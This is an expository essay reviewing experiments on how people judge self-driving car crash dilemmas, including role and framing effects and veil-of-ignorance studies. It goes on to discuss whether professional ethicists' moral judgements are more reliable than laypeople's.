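Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) ran seven such studies for *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, Americans chose whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 32.4 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 30.7 per cent of those who imagined watching and 22.8 per cent of those who imagined being the pedestrian. The role changed the answers by about ten percentage points, but two thirds of the "passengers" still chose their own death. A time limit had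 a larger effect. Among people who had to answer within about five seconds, 21.5 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those who had half a minute.

The last study brought 128 people into a laboratory in Denmark. Each judged the same 28 crashes three times, first as an observer and then as a passenger and a pedestrian, in random order. With plenty of time to answer, they sacrificed the pedestrians 43 per cent of the time as pedestrians, 50 per cent as observers and 58 per cent as passengers. Under time pressure, the figures were 32, 39 and 55 per cent. Because the crashes were the same, the people in them deserved the same protection each time. However, participants could easily see that the researchers were varying their role, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers too.

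Details with no obvious moral importance can matter as much as the role. In another study, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front left seat to the back seat. Among people who imagined being that passenger, the share who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian rose from 18.4 to 44.9 per cent, although the car drove itself in both pictures. The researchers suspect that people hold anyone in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. Each percentage is based on only about 50 people, but a smaller shift also appeared in the other two roles.

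Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) found a narrower effect in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. They showed 184 people crashes in virtual reality from the position of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Some saw a self-driving car and others a human driver. When the car could avoid two pedestrians by hitting a parked van, almost everyone in all three positions wanted it to hit the van. When the alternative was driving off a cliff, opinions split. The odds of accepting this were 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, and 3.6 times as high for pedestrians as for passengers. If a third of passengers accepted it, for example, about 73 per cent of observers and 64 per cent of pedestrians would.

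In the same study, the participants' position did not significantly affect whether they would endanger children or adults, or people on the pavement or on the road, even when they stood in one of the groups at risk. In a second study, which showed simple animations to 368 people online, participants in all positions largely agreed that a self-driving car should endanger fewer people. They disagreed more about when a human driver should do so. Self-interest therefore seems to affect judgements mainly when the choice is between people inside the car and people outside it, and the passengers are in grave danger.

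Mayer and colleagues tested how many lives must be at stake before people set that self-interest aside. In four experiments, 1,390 people in Germany judged crashes with one passenger and up to ten pedestrians, or one pedestrian and up to ten passengers. Participants who judged as passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice the people in the car, and those who judged as pedestrians were the most willing. But most passengers would give up their own lives to save several pedestrians, and most pedestrians would do the same for several passengers. Observers tended to side with the larger group. When there were five or more pedestrians, their answers did not differ significantly from the pedestrians' answers.

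People might claim to be self-sacrificing only because it looks good. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people, who each imagined being a lone pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0 per cent said the car should kill the five passengers to save the pedestrian. The other participants answered in a way that concealed their individual opinions. Some of them saw that statement paired with "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither.

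Official statistics show that 15.8 per cent of Germans are born in those two months. If a share *s* of the group wants the car to kill the five, the share who answer "both or neither" should be 0.158*s* + 0.842(1 − *s*). The researchers can therefore work out *s* for the group without knowing what any one person thinks. This method gave 40.1 per cent, almost the same as the direct question. In an earlier study of hygiene during the Covid-19 pandemic, 94.5 per cent of people said they washed their hands properly when asked directly, but a similar method put the share at 78.1 per cent, so this kind of method can expose flattering answers. The willingness to die for five others therefore seems sincere, at least as an opinion about an imaginary crash.

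The "pedestrians" in all these experiments were people imagining that they were on foot. Random assignment makes this a good way to isolate the effect of the role, because the same kinds of people are assigned to each role. But this method can't show what people who cycle every day have learned about heavy traffic, or how much risk they would accept from a passing car.

The experiments are also least helpful for conflicts between one person inside the car and one outside, which occur often on the road and are where engineers most need an answer. Only 23 per cent of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing the passenger in that case, whereas most of Frank and colleagues' participants chose to do so in every role, and the Moral Machine's visitors favoured pedestrians only slightly. The studies worded and illustrated the question differently, which may explain the disagreement,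 but none of these figures is a secure basis for deciding how to divide risk between a passenger and a cyclist.

### What people say when they do not know their role

If knowing their own position biases people's judgements, an experimenter can try to take that knowledge away. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. In the economist John Harsanyi's more mathematical version, each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone affected and chooses the option with the best average result.

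Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, among other cases, in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Participants imagined a crash involving nine pedestrians and one passenger, and supposed that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten, according to Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*. They would then have a 90 per cent chance of survival if the car saved the pedestrians, but only 10 per cent if it saved its passenger. People who first reasoned in this way were more likely than others to favour requiring cars to save the greater number. Huang and colleagues report that simply taking other people's perspectives did not explain the effect.

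Rawls rejected Harsanyi's rule. He thought people behind the veil should make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. In a crash with only two options, somebody dies either way, so the worst position is equally bad under both and maximin alone favours neither. The experiment therefore depends on Harsanyi's version of the veil, and someone who rejects that version has less reason to be persuaded by the result.

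In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022) object that the odds in this experiment make saving the nine the selfish choice too. They instead gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. A purely selfish person would then have no reason to prefer either car, so a preference for saving more lives is better evidence of a moral view. But even odds give the lone passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, whereas Huang and colleagues gave every person the same weight, as Harsanyi intended.

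In three experiments, Martin and colleagues found that showing participants the crash from both inside and outside the car removed the gap between what they judged moral and what they would buy. Participants became more willing to buy and ride in the utilitarian car, and to spend more on it. The researchers conclude that the gap appeared in earlier surveys because participants saw the crash only from inside the car.

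This conclusion goes too far. Buyers are pedestrians too, but the cars that endanger them on foot belong to other people. Anna's own car will never run her over, so when she chooses it she has no reason to imagine an even chance of being in front of it. The even odds leave out the cause of the problem, which is that buyers know they will be inside the car they choose. The experiments do suggest that people might accept a common rule more readily if they thought about all their journeys, on foot as well as by car. This is relevant to the opposition to mandates, because the participants who rejected regulation in 2015 had been imagining themselves as passengers.

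Veil experiments have changed opinions outside traffic too. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a paper from the Covid-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people to decide who should receive a scarce ventilator while imagining they did not know whether they were young or old. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, this reversed older people's opposition to favouring the young. However, when Bruno and colleagues revealed information about people's roles step by step, the effect of the veil seemed to depend on the order in which they revealed it.

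### Letting each owner choose

Carmakers could avoid imposing one rule on everybody by letting each owner set the car's priorities. An article in The Conversation argues for this, using the same tunnel dilemma and medical comparison as Quartz. On this view, no answer to the dilemma is right for everyone, so any answer that designers build into every car will be arbitrary, and imposing one on the person inside is paternalistic.

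Paternalism means overriding someone's wishes for her own good. The charge of paternalism is fair if an owner would rather die than kill a child and the manufacturer makes the car protect her anyway. But if she wants the car to hit the child, a rule that forbids it is not paternalistic, because it protects someone else who had no say in her choice. The argument from autonomy therefore supports, at most, a setting that lets an owner accept more risk for herself but not pass more of it to others. Even that setting would need limits, since it would also increase the risk to her children in the back seat.

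In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) reject letting owners choose how their cars are programmed. They expect that owners would program their cars to save people like themselves or, more likely, their own families, creating a collective action problem in which each person's self-interest leads to the worst result for all. In their view, governments should set the rule and, if the public is reluctant to buy the more ethical car, use incentives or even coercion.

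The surveys support part of this prediction. People say they would rather buy a car that protects them and their families, and Anna and Ben would each choose that setting and both end up at 6. There is less evidence that owners would favour strangers who resemble them, since almost 90 per cent of participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status. Letting owners choose would also complicate blame. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a program is responsible for the harm it does. If the law held buyers responsible, manufacturers would have a reason to offer the choice whether or not it made anybody safer.

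An owner could shift risk to others without seeing a question about tunnels. Suppose a car offers a brisk driving style that approaches crosswalks faster and leaves cyclists less room. An owner who selects it saves a few minutes a day and slightly increases the danger to everyone she passes. The menu might list this as a comfort setting, like seat firmness, and she might never think of it as a moral choice. A rule about owner-chosen ethics that covered only unavoidable crashes would not apply to this setting.

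### Do the surveys create the conflict?

The philosophers Furey and Hill (2020) think it is a mistake to see a conflict between moral cars and marketable ones. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, they argue that this mistake comes largely from the Moral Machine, because its crash scenarios make morality look like only a matter of saving the most lives.

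They offer two cases in which morality may not require minimising deaths. In one, a trolley is heading for five strangers, and you can divert it only onto a track where it will kill your own four children. Most people think you may leave the lever alone. In the other, a car must hit one of two vehicles, only one of which has a passenger wearing a seat belt. That passenger is more likely to survive, so a car that minimised deaths would hit the vehicle with the more careful passenger, which seems wrong. If morality includes special duties to one's family and forbids penalising people for being careful, a parent who wants a protective car may not be acting against it.

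These cases show that minimising deaths is too simple a rule, but not that the conflict is unreal. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked about family members, participants still leaned towards the sacrifice. Their crashes set ten or more strangers against one or two people in the car, whereas Furey and Hill's trolley case sets five against four. People may therefore believe in a duty to their families that is outweighed when enough other lives are at stake. Such a duty also does not solve the collective action problem. If Anna and Ben each buy a car to protect their own children, and the children also walk to school, both families still end up with a risk of 6 instead of 4.

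Timing also counts against blaming the Moral Machine, because the surveys that found the conflict ended in November 2015 and the website opened in June 2016. Furey and Hill answer a similar objection by saying that if the confusion is older than the project, there is all the more reason to correct it. They may be right, but if the confusion is older, their claim that the project is largely responsible for it is weaker.

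Furey and Hill have a more plausible complaint about publicity. Very few accidents resemble trolley dilemmas, and most result from human error. They therefore argue that self-driving cars would prevent far more deaths than they caused, even if the cars handled every dilemma wrongly. If talk of cars that kill their passengers frightens buyers away, slower adoption will cause deaths.

The 2015 surveys can't show whether asking people about fatal dilemmas frightens them, because every participant read about such a crash before answering. A fair test would ask one randomly chosen group about fatal dilemmas and another about ordinary driving, then ask both whether they would ride in a self-driving car. If the first group were more reluctant, researchers would have a good reason to ask the public about speeds and passing distances instead.

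## Are ethicists' judgements more reliable than other people's?

Ordinary people's answers about self-driving car crashes depend on how a question describes the options and on where in the car they imagine sitting. Professional ethicists spend years thinking about cases like these. If their training makes them less affected by such details, anyone writing a decision rule for a car has a good reason to give their judgements extra weight.

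Philosophers call the idea that ethicists' judgements are more reliable the expertise defence, because they first used it to defend their own methods. Moral philosophers often test a principle by asking whether its implications seem right in an imaginary case, such as the trolley dilemma. Experiments then showed that people's reactions to such cases can change with the wording or the order in which the cases appear, which made the reactions look like poor evidence. Defenders of the method replied that nearly all the participants had been laypeople, usually students. Physicists don't revise their theories because students have mistaken hunches about falling objects, and the defenders argued that ethics should likewise rely on the reactions of trained ethicists.

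### What training might do

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence rests on two factual claims: that philosophers' reactions differ from other people's, and that irrelevant factors influence them less.

Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, finds nothing in philosophy like the gap in judgement between chess masters and ordinary players. A player of international-master strength loses to an average club player about six times in a thousand games. Horvath notes that professional philosophers and laypeople mostly give similar verdicts about cases, and that even a leading philosopher would worry if students disagreed with him about one. A more modest claim than the chess comparison is that ethicists have much the same moral sense as everyone else but are better at screening out distortions, which, if true, would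 be enough to make them more reliable.

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen describes mistakes that a philosophical education could help people avoid. They may misunderstand a case, for instance by missing that the man on the footbridge has not agreed to die. They may react to something irrelevant, such as whether diverting a trolley is against the law. Or they may lack a distinction they need, such as the one between overriding someone's right for a good enough reason and simply violating it.

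The main reason to doubt that ethicists' judgements are more reliable is that moral trade-offs have no record of right answers, so philosophers rarely find out when they are wrong. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, replies that philosophers do receive enough feedback. Colleagues do object when a verdict seems odd, but they can only correct mistakes they don't share, and a misleading description of a case may mislead all of them in the same way.

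### Changing the order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar with diverting it by a switch. Another contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer your own. Order changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. Among the philosophers, 73 per cent rated pushing and switching alike if they read about the push first, compared with 54 per cent if they read about the switch first.

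The order of the cases also appeared to change which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read about the switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read about the push first. If this result were reliable, a carmaker could not avoid order effects by asking ethicists for principles instead of verdicts.

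Some of these philosophers, though, may never have settled their views, or may have answered without much thought. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. The researchers had reason to expect the philosophers to do well, because earlier research had found that philosophers are better than other people at simple arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers.

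Each participant judged the switch case and one other, in which a person either pushed someone in front of the boxcar or dropped him in front of it through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who judged the push and the switch | 24% | 45% |
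| Everyone who judged the trapdoor and the switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Ratings of the switch case changed most. They averaged 3.2 when people read it first, but 4.2 when people had just judged someone who pushed or dropped a man to his death. Ratings of the push hardly changed, averaging 5.5 and 5.2. The participants seem to have had a firm view of pushing and adjusted their weaker view of the switch to match it.

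Philosophers and other academics did not differ significantly in how much the order of the trolley cases changed their judgements. But philosophers tended to shift less, and if training made no difference, a tendency at least that strong would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The results therefore do not rule out some benefit from a philosophical education.

Ethics specialists showed no sign of that benefit. The share who rated the two acts alike was 26 per cent in one order and 56 per cent in the other. Only 99 specialists were in this comparison, so if about half of them saw each order, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 percentage points.

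It is much less certain that specialists are more easily swayed than other philosophers, though the table might suggest it. The difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made eleven such comparisons, which increases the risk that one looks striking by chance. The comparisons among philosophers also had little statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the effect, measured in odds, was roughly three to five times as large in one group as in the other. So the study shows that order of presentation affects specialists' judgements, but it can't rule out that specialists are somewhat less affected than other philosophers.

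Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a random half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others. They were more likely to see a moral difference between pushing someone and flipping a switch, but the order of the cases influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. According to Kauppinen, about 23 per cent of the philosophers who had to reflect rated the two acts alike when the cases came in one order, and 39 per cent did when the order was reversed.

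The order effect was also not noticeably smaller among the 77 per cent of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, the 40 per cent who said they had held a stable opinion about them, or the 20 per cent who considered themselves experts on the subject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise at which the effect shrank, but they still doubt that order would sway someone who has published on trolley cases for decades.

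The earlier result about principles was not replicated. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second. However, the share who thought it better or worse to harm someone face to face did change depending on whether they had judged a push or a trapdoor. The evidence that irrelevant features of cases can distort philosophers' principles is therefore mixed, and considerably weaker than the evidence that they can distort verdicts.

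### Counting deaths or lives saved

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. The safe programme saves 200 of them. The risky programme has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that under the safe programme 600 people "will die". A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure but different numbers.

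An engineer may face a choice with this structure when a car can either accept a certain but minor collision or try a manoeuvre that will probably avoid any collision but could cause a much worse one. The engineer's preference should not depend on whether they count the people injured or the people unharmed.

Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the risky programme when the description gave the number of lives saved, and 79 per cent when it gave the number of deaths. Among the other academics, the share rose from 43 to 83 per cent. The rise was slightly larger for philosophers, but the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

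This comparison had more statistical power than the ones among philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's calculations imply about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a benefit if training had roughly halved the framing effect, so that the philosophers' share rose from 32 to 57 per cent instead of to 79. They could have missed a smaller benefit, but their results don't suggest one.

Since chance decided who read which description, at least about 47 per cent of the philosophers would have made the other choice if they had read the other wording. The true share could be higher, because some people may switch in the opposite direction and cancel others out. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects unless they also show the same person both versions.

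### Five biases in one study

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann looked for a wider range of weaknesses by showing ethicists and laypeople five cases, each with a different irrelevant feature. They registered their predictions and methods in advance.

In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can lure it away with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Every participant read about both outcomes. Some then rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five being saved. Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. The ending significantly influenced laypeople but not ethicists.

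A choice between a safe and a risky programme, similar to the disease case, swayed both groups, but ethicists less. The other three cases tested whether people are swayed by how they mentally group gains and losses, by an extra option that makes another look better, and by reading about "you" instead of a third person. Ethicists had no significant advantage in any of these three. Averaged over all five cases, ethicists were less susceptible, but the difference was not statistically significant.

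Even the two advantages are less certain than they look. If a researcher runs five independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for this because they regarded the biases as separate phenomena. When a reader asked, they acknowledged that the result for the risky programme would remain statistically significant after a correction but the one for the shark would not. They still thought the shark result would probably replicate, partly because other research had found the same effect in laypeople.

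The ethicists' advantage with the risky programme is hard to reconcile with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, which showed none. The comparison groups may partly explain the difference. Most of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers had doctorates, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, so in Horvath and Wiegmann's study any general benefit of higher education would have looked like a benefit of studying ethics. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to this kind of framing than college students, so professional training does not reliably help.

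Ethicists can also be swayed by options that nobody would choose. Kauppinen describes an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer in which 32 per cent of ethicists accepted pushing a man off a footbridge when they saw that case first. The figure was 55 per cent among ethicists who first saw a complicated case with six options. Reviewing an elaborate crash scenario first could therefore change a panel's conclusion about a simple one.

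### A bias that did not replicate

Horvath and Wiegmann included the case about "you" because of an earlier finding by Tobia and colleagues, who gave students and philosophers a story in which a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free the rest if a visitor kills one. The visitor was "you" in some copies and "Jim" in others. Among 40 students, 19 per cent thought they would have a duty to shoot, and 53 per cent thought Jim would. Among 62 philosophers, the pattern reversed, with 36 per cent thinking they would have the duty and only 9 per cent thinking Jim would.

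In a second experiment, on diverting a trolley with a switch, 89 per cent of 49 philosophers said they were permitted to divert it, but only 64 per cent said that "John" was. Students in earlier research had been more permissive towards John than towards themselves. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers were as biased as students, but in the opposite direction.

Only about 30 philosophers read each version, so 9 per cent is about three people. The participants also came from every branch of philosophy, and Tobia and colleagues accepted that their results did not seriously challenge the claim that ethicists in particular are experts. In their much larger study, Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant difference between the first-person and third-person versions in either group. They mention another failed replication and think the effect probably does not exist.

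Horvath is equally doubtful about a related experiment in which the smell of disinfectant seemed to influence philosophers' moral judgements. That experiment relied on priming, in which a cue unrelated to the task is supposed to influence people's answers. Knobe writes in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025) that priming research has suffered spectacular replication failures, while research on framing still looks very solid. The case against the expertise defence is therefore strongest where it rests on experiments about wording and order.

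Some results are more favourable to philosophers. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) asked philosophers and laypeople about an imaginary machine that gives people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Some laypeople refuse to enter it themselves but would advise a stranger to do so. According to Horvath, the philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople across versions of the story, although Löhr did not think this vindicated the expertise defence.

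### Judges and lawyers

Practice with moral cases seems to offer little protection, but practice with real consequences might offer more. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Everyone read stories in which one person injured or killed another, either deliberately or by accident. Half the participants read gruesome descriptions of the harm and half read plain ones.

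The gruesome language led people without legal training to judge the acts as morally worse, but it had no significant effect on the judges or attorneys. Criminal lawyers read descriptions of injuries throughout their careers and have to set their disgust aside, so they may have learned to resist this influence. But the comparison group had mixed levels of education, and people who are easily upset by violence may avoid criminal law. The study can't separate these explanations, and only about two dozen judges read each kind of description.

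Legal experience did not remove another inconsistency. All three groups rated an injury as more severe if it was deliberate, even though the range of injuries was the same. Baez and colleagues describe the professionals as less biased here because they rated accidental harm as less severe than the comparison group did. But the professionals rated deliberate harm about as severely as everyone else, so the gap between their ratings of equivalent injuries was wider. If intention should not affect ratings of how badly a victim is hurt, the professionals did worse on this measure.

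Baez and colleagues also cite evidence that random numbers can influence the sentences that legal experts recommend. Legal practice seems to protect people from some distortions but not others. Horvath and Wiegmann similarly conclude that experiments might show that ethicists resist a particular influence under particular conditions, but that nobody can tell in advance which influence it will be.

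### Are these effects really mistakes?

Someone who reads two cases may learn something from the first that helps her judge the second, in which case a change in her answer doesn't show that her judgement is unreliable. This explanation is plausible for a student new to the trolley problem, but less plausible for ethicists who have taught it for years. It also can't explain why two groups of ethicists who have read the same two cases disagree about whether the acts are equally bad.

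The two wordings of the disease case might also convey different information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the safe programme really is more attractive when the description counts lives saved. But then the wording should have influenced participants' choices equally in both disasters they read about, and it had less influence in the second. Philosophers who knew this kind of problem should also have realised that the numbers were exact, yet they were no harder to sway.

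Kauppinen objects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how good or bad the acts in the trolley cases were, whereas philosophers usually want to know whether an act is permissible. Someone can consistently think that two acts are both wrong and that one is worse, so it is hard to tell what a philosopher who rated the two cases differently believed about permissibility. This objection does not explain why the ratings depended on the order of the cases.

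Kauppinen attributes the order effect to conflicting good reasons in each case, such as the reason to save more people and the reason not to use anyone as a means. Reading about the push first draws attention to the man who dies, and he then seems more important in the switch case too. On this account, ethicists are responding to something morally relevant, but the order influences how much weight they give it. An engineer writing a decision rule needs that weight, and an ethicist whose weights depend on what she has just read can't supply a precise one.

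Ethicists' judgements can still have value despite these findings. The philosopher Theodore Bach objects that critics wrongly treat psychological bias as incompatible with reliability. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram can still be used to distinguish a child from an adult. The trolley results are consistent with this, since the order of the cases barely changed ratings of the push and mainly affected ratings of the less clear-cut switch case. Laypeople choosing who should receive a kidney also gave their least stable answers when the choice was hard. Ethicists can be trusted on easy questions, such as whether a car should run over a pedestrian to save its passenger ten seconds, but so can almost anyone else. People might want an expert for difficult cases, where the evidence that ethicists' judgements are unusually stable is weakest.

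### Is a short questionnaire a fair test?

Kauppinen thinks the experiments put ethicists in conditions where they can't use their skill. A philosopher at work considers a case to test an idea, such as whether it is always wrong to harm one person to save others, and compares it with similar cases. A philosopher taking a survey gets a few lines of text without knowing what depends on the answer. Her reputation is not at stake, and she may just want to finish.

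The experiment with forced reflection partly answers this. Its participants had to think about variants and opposing arguments, as philosophers do, and order still influenced them. But they had only a minute and a half at a computer, with nobody there to challenge a weak answer. Bach also objects that such experiments are unrealistic and overlook how philosophers reflect on cases together. Ethicists who had days to study a question, and colleagues to argue with, might be much steadier.

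But context can also distort judgement. Kauppinen reports the philosopher Regina Rini's warning that philosophers are best placed to think through a case when they already have a theory in mind, which is also when they are most likely to see what the theory predicts. An ethicist who has defended the equal treatment of passengers and pedestrians for twenty years may give the same answer however a case is worded because she no longer considers any other, so her consistency would be poor evidence that she is right.

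Kauppinen doubts that any experiment could measure skill with such cases. He is confident that certain philosophers have this skill because he has read many of their books. A regulator could do little with that evidence, though it might satisfy another philosopher. Researchers could at least give ethicists and engineers the same detailed brief about how closely a car may pass a cyclist, randomly varying whether it gives the number of injuries caused or injuries avoided, and let each group discuss it for a week.

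If ethicists' skill depends on context, as Kauppinen's defence implies, a carmaker that sends a hundred of them a one-page questionnaire about crashes will mostly collect quick reactions, which deserve little more weight than those of other educated people. To get better judgements, it would have to give them traffic data and time to disagree with one another. It would also have to ask for their reasons, since many philosophers think an ethicist's real skill lies in argument.

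## What can ethicists add besides their own reactions?

An ethicist who advises a carmaker could be useful in three ways. She might know the right answer, for example that a car should wait behind a cyclist rather than squeeze past. She might notice considerations that others have missed, such as that only the passenger chose the car. Or she might test arguments for consistency. If the company says it never trades other people's safety for a passenger's time, she can point out that it does so whenever it lets the car drive faster than walking pace.

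People can have one of these abilities without the others. A novelist may see what matters to everyone in a quarrel and still argue badly, while a logician may work out what a principle implies and not notice that the principle is cruel. The experiments on order and wording mainly tested ethicists' verdicts, so they are mostly evidence against the idea that ethicists know the right answers. They don't show whether ethicists are good at finding flaws in arguments.

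### Are there moral experts?

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading philosophers denied that their profession could offer moral guidance, including two whom Singer (2015) discusses in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so philosophers could analyse them but had no special authority to recommend any. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks.

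Singer argues in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who has neither. He accepts that being honest or charitable is often simple for anyone who cares about it. But the two can conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, you could tell him or give the money to famine relief, and caring about both honesty and charity does not settle which you should do. You have to gather facts, decide which are relevant, combine them with a basic moral position and watch for bias in your own favour. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how farmers treat animals and how much animals can suffer, and must allow for the fact that she likes the taste.

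That conclusion is a prediction, and the bias experiments give little support to its claim about bias. The claim about time is also weak, because time would help anybody. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, adds that if two people reason from the same starting points to the same conclusions, the slower one is not the greater expert. That leaves familiarity with moral concepts and arguments, which ethicists do have more of than most people.

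The philosopher David Archard doubts that philosophers can know moral truths that are out of other people's reach. He argues that they anchor their theories in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implied that torturing children for fun was acceptable, philosophers would give up the theory and keep the common belief. Archard rejects two more familiar reasons for scepticism, that philosophers disagree and that nobody can tell which of them is right. He allows that philosophers may be better at developing a full set of moral judgements, but thinks that respect for autonomy and democracy should stop them from wanting anyone to defer to them.

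Gordon (2014) rejects Archard's main argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, and Singer's work suggests one way to do so. People may share moral premises without being equally good at working out what follows from them. Singer gives the example of the traditional doctrine that all human life has equal worth, whatever its quality. The Roman Catholic Church holds this doctrine, yet allows doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness. Singer argues that the usual justifications for this permission depend on a judgement about the patient's quality of life, which the doctrine forbids. If he is right, many people hold contradictory beliefs, and it took a philosopher's skill to show this.

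But finding a contradiction doesn't show which belief to abandon. Singer acknowledges this, saying his opponents can avoid his conclusion by deciding that it is wrong to withdraw the respirator. His reply therefore defends philosophers' ability to test beliefs for consistency. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they know which answer is right, and Archard's objection to that claim still has force.

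### What an argument changes that a poll does not

A carmaker deciding whether a car that cannot avoid a collision may favour a child over a pensioner could poll the public. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, most participants wanted the car to ignore age, and nearly all the rest wanted it to save the young. From such a poll, the company would learn which view is more popular, but not why people hold it or what else that view would commit them to.

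An ethicist would ask the people who favour children for their reason. Some might say that a child has more years left to lose. But that reason would also favour a healthy person of 50 over a sick one, and women over men, since women live longer on average. In the same surveys, even larger majorities wanted the car to ignore gender. Anyone who agrees with those majorities and favours children for their remaining years must change one of those views or find another reason for favouring children.

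Others might say that everybody deserves a chance to grow old. This reason depends on how long people have already lived, so it does not favour women or the healthy, but it does favour a 40-year-old over a 60-year-old, which its supporters may not have intended. Still others might say that children can't judge traffic as well as adults. That is a good reason to slow down near a school, and equally for a confused adult, but it is little help in deciding whom to hit if slowing down fails.

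People who want the car to ignore age also need to justify their view. A rule that protects children can protect each person at some stage of life, because everyone who reaches 80 was once 8. This weakens the comparison they may draw with favouring one race, since people don't change race as they grow older. Opponents of the rule would do better to argue that a pensioner's remaining years matter as much to her as a child's do to him.

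This shows the company that "save the young" could mean several different rules, though it does not settle whether age may count. One of those rules would also require the car to save women before men, and another is really about speed limits. The company could drop the reasons that nobody is willing to apply consistently and put the rest to the public. It might also be able to act on the concern about children's judgement straight away, without deciding whose life matters more.

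### Arguments for other people to use

Mintz-Woo bases his account of philosophers' role on this kind of work. A strong moral expert, in his terms, knows the correct moral position and can work out what follows from it, while a weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can do the same for each. The strong expert produces sound arguments, meaning that the premises are true and the conclusions follow from them. The weak expert promises only that the conclusions follow.

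Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers should claim only weak expertise. A political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral view just as often as a philosopher, and even if one group did better, nobody has a reliable way to find out which. But knowing the main moral theories and how they work is largely a philosopher's job. Mintz-Woo accepts that bias can affect philosophers' verdicts but doubts that it affects their reasoning skills as much. He cites research by Prinzing and Vazquez which found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning. Philosophy may attract people who already reason well, but where the skill came from does not have to matter to an organisation that needs a good reasoner.

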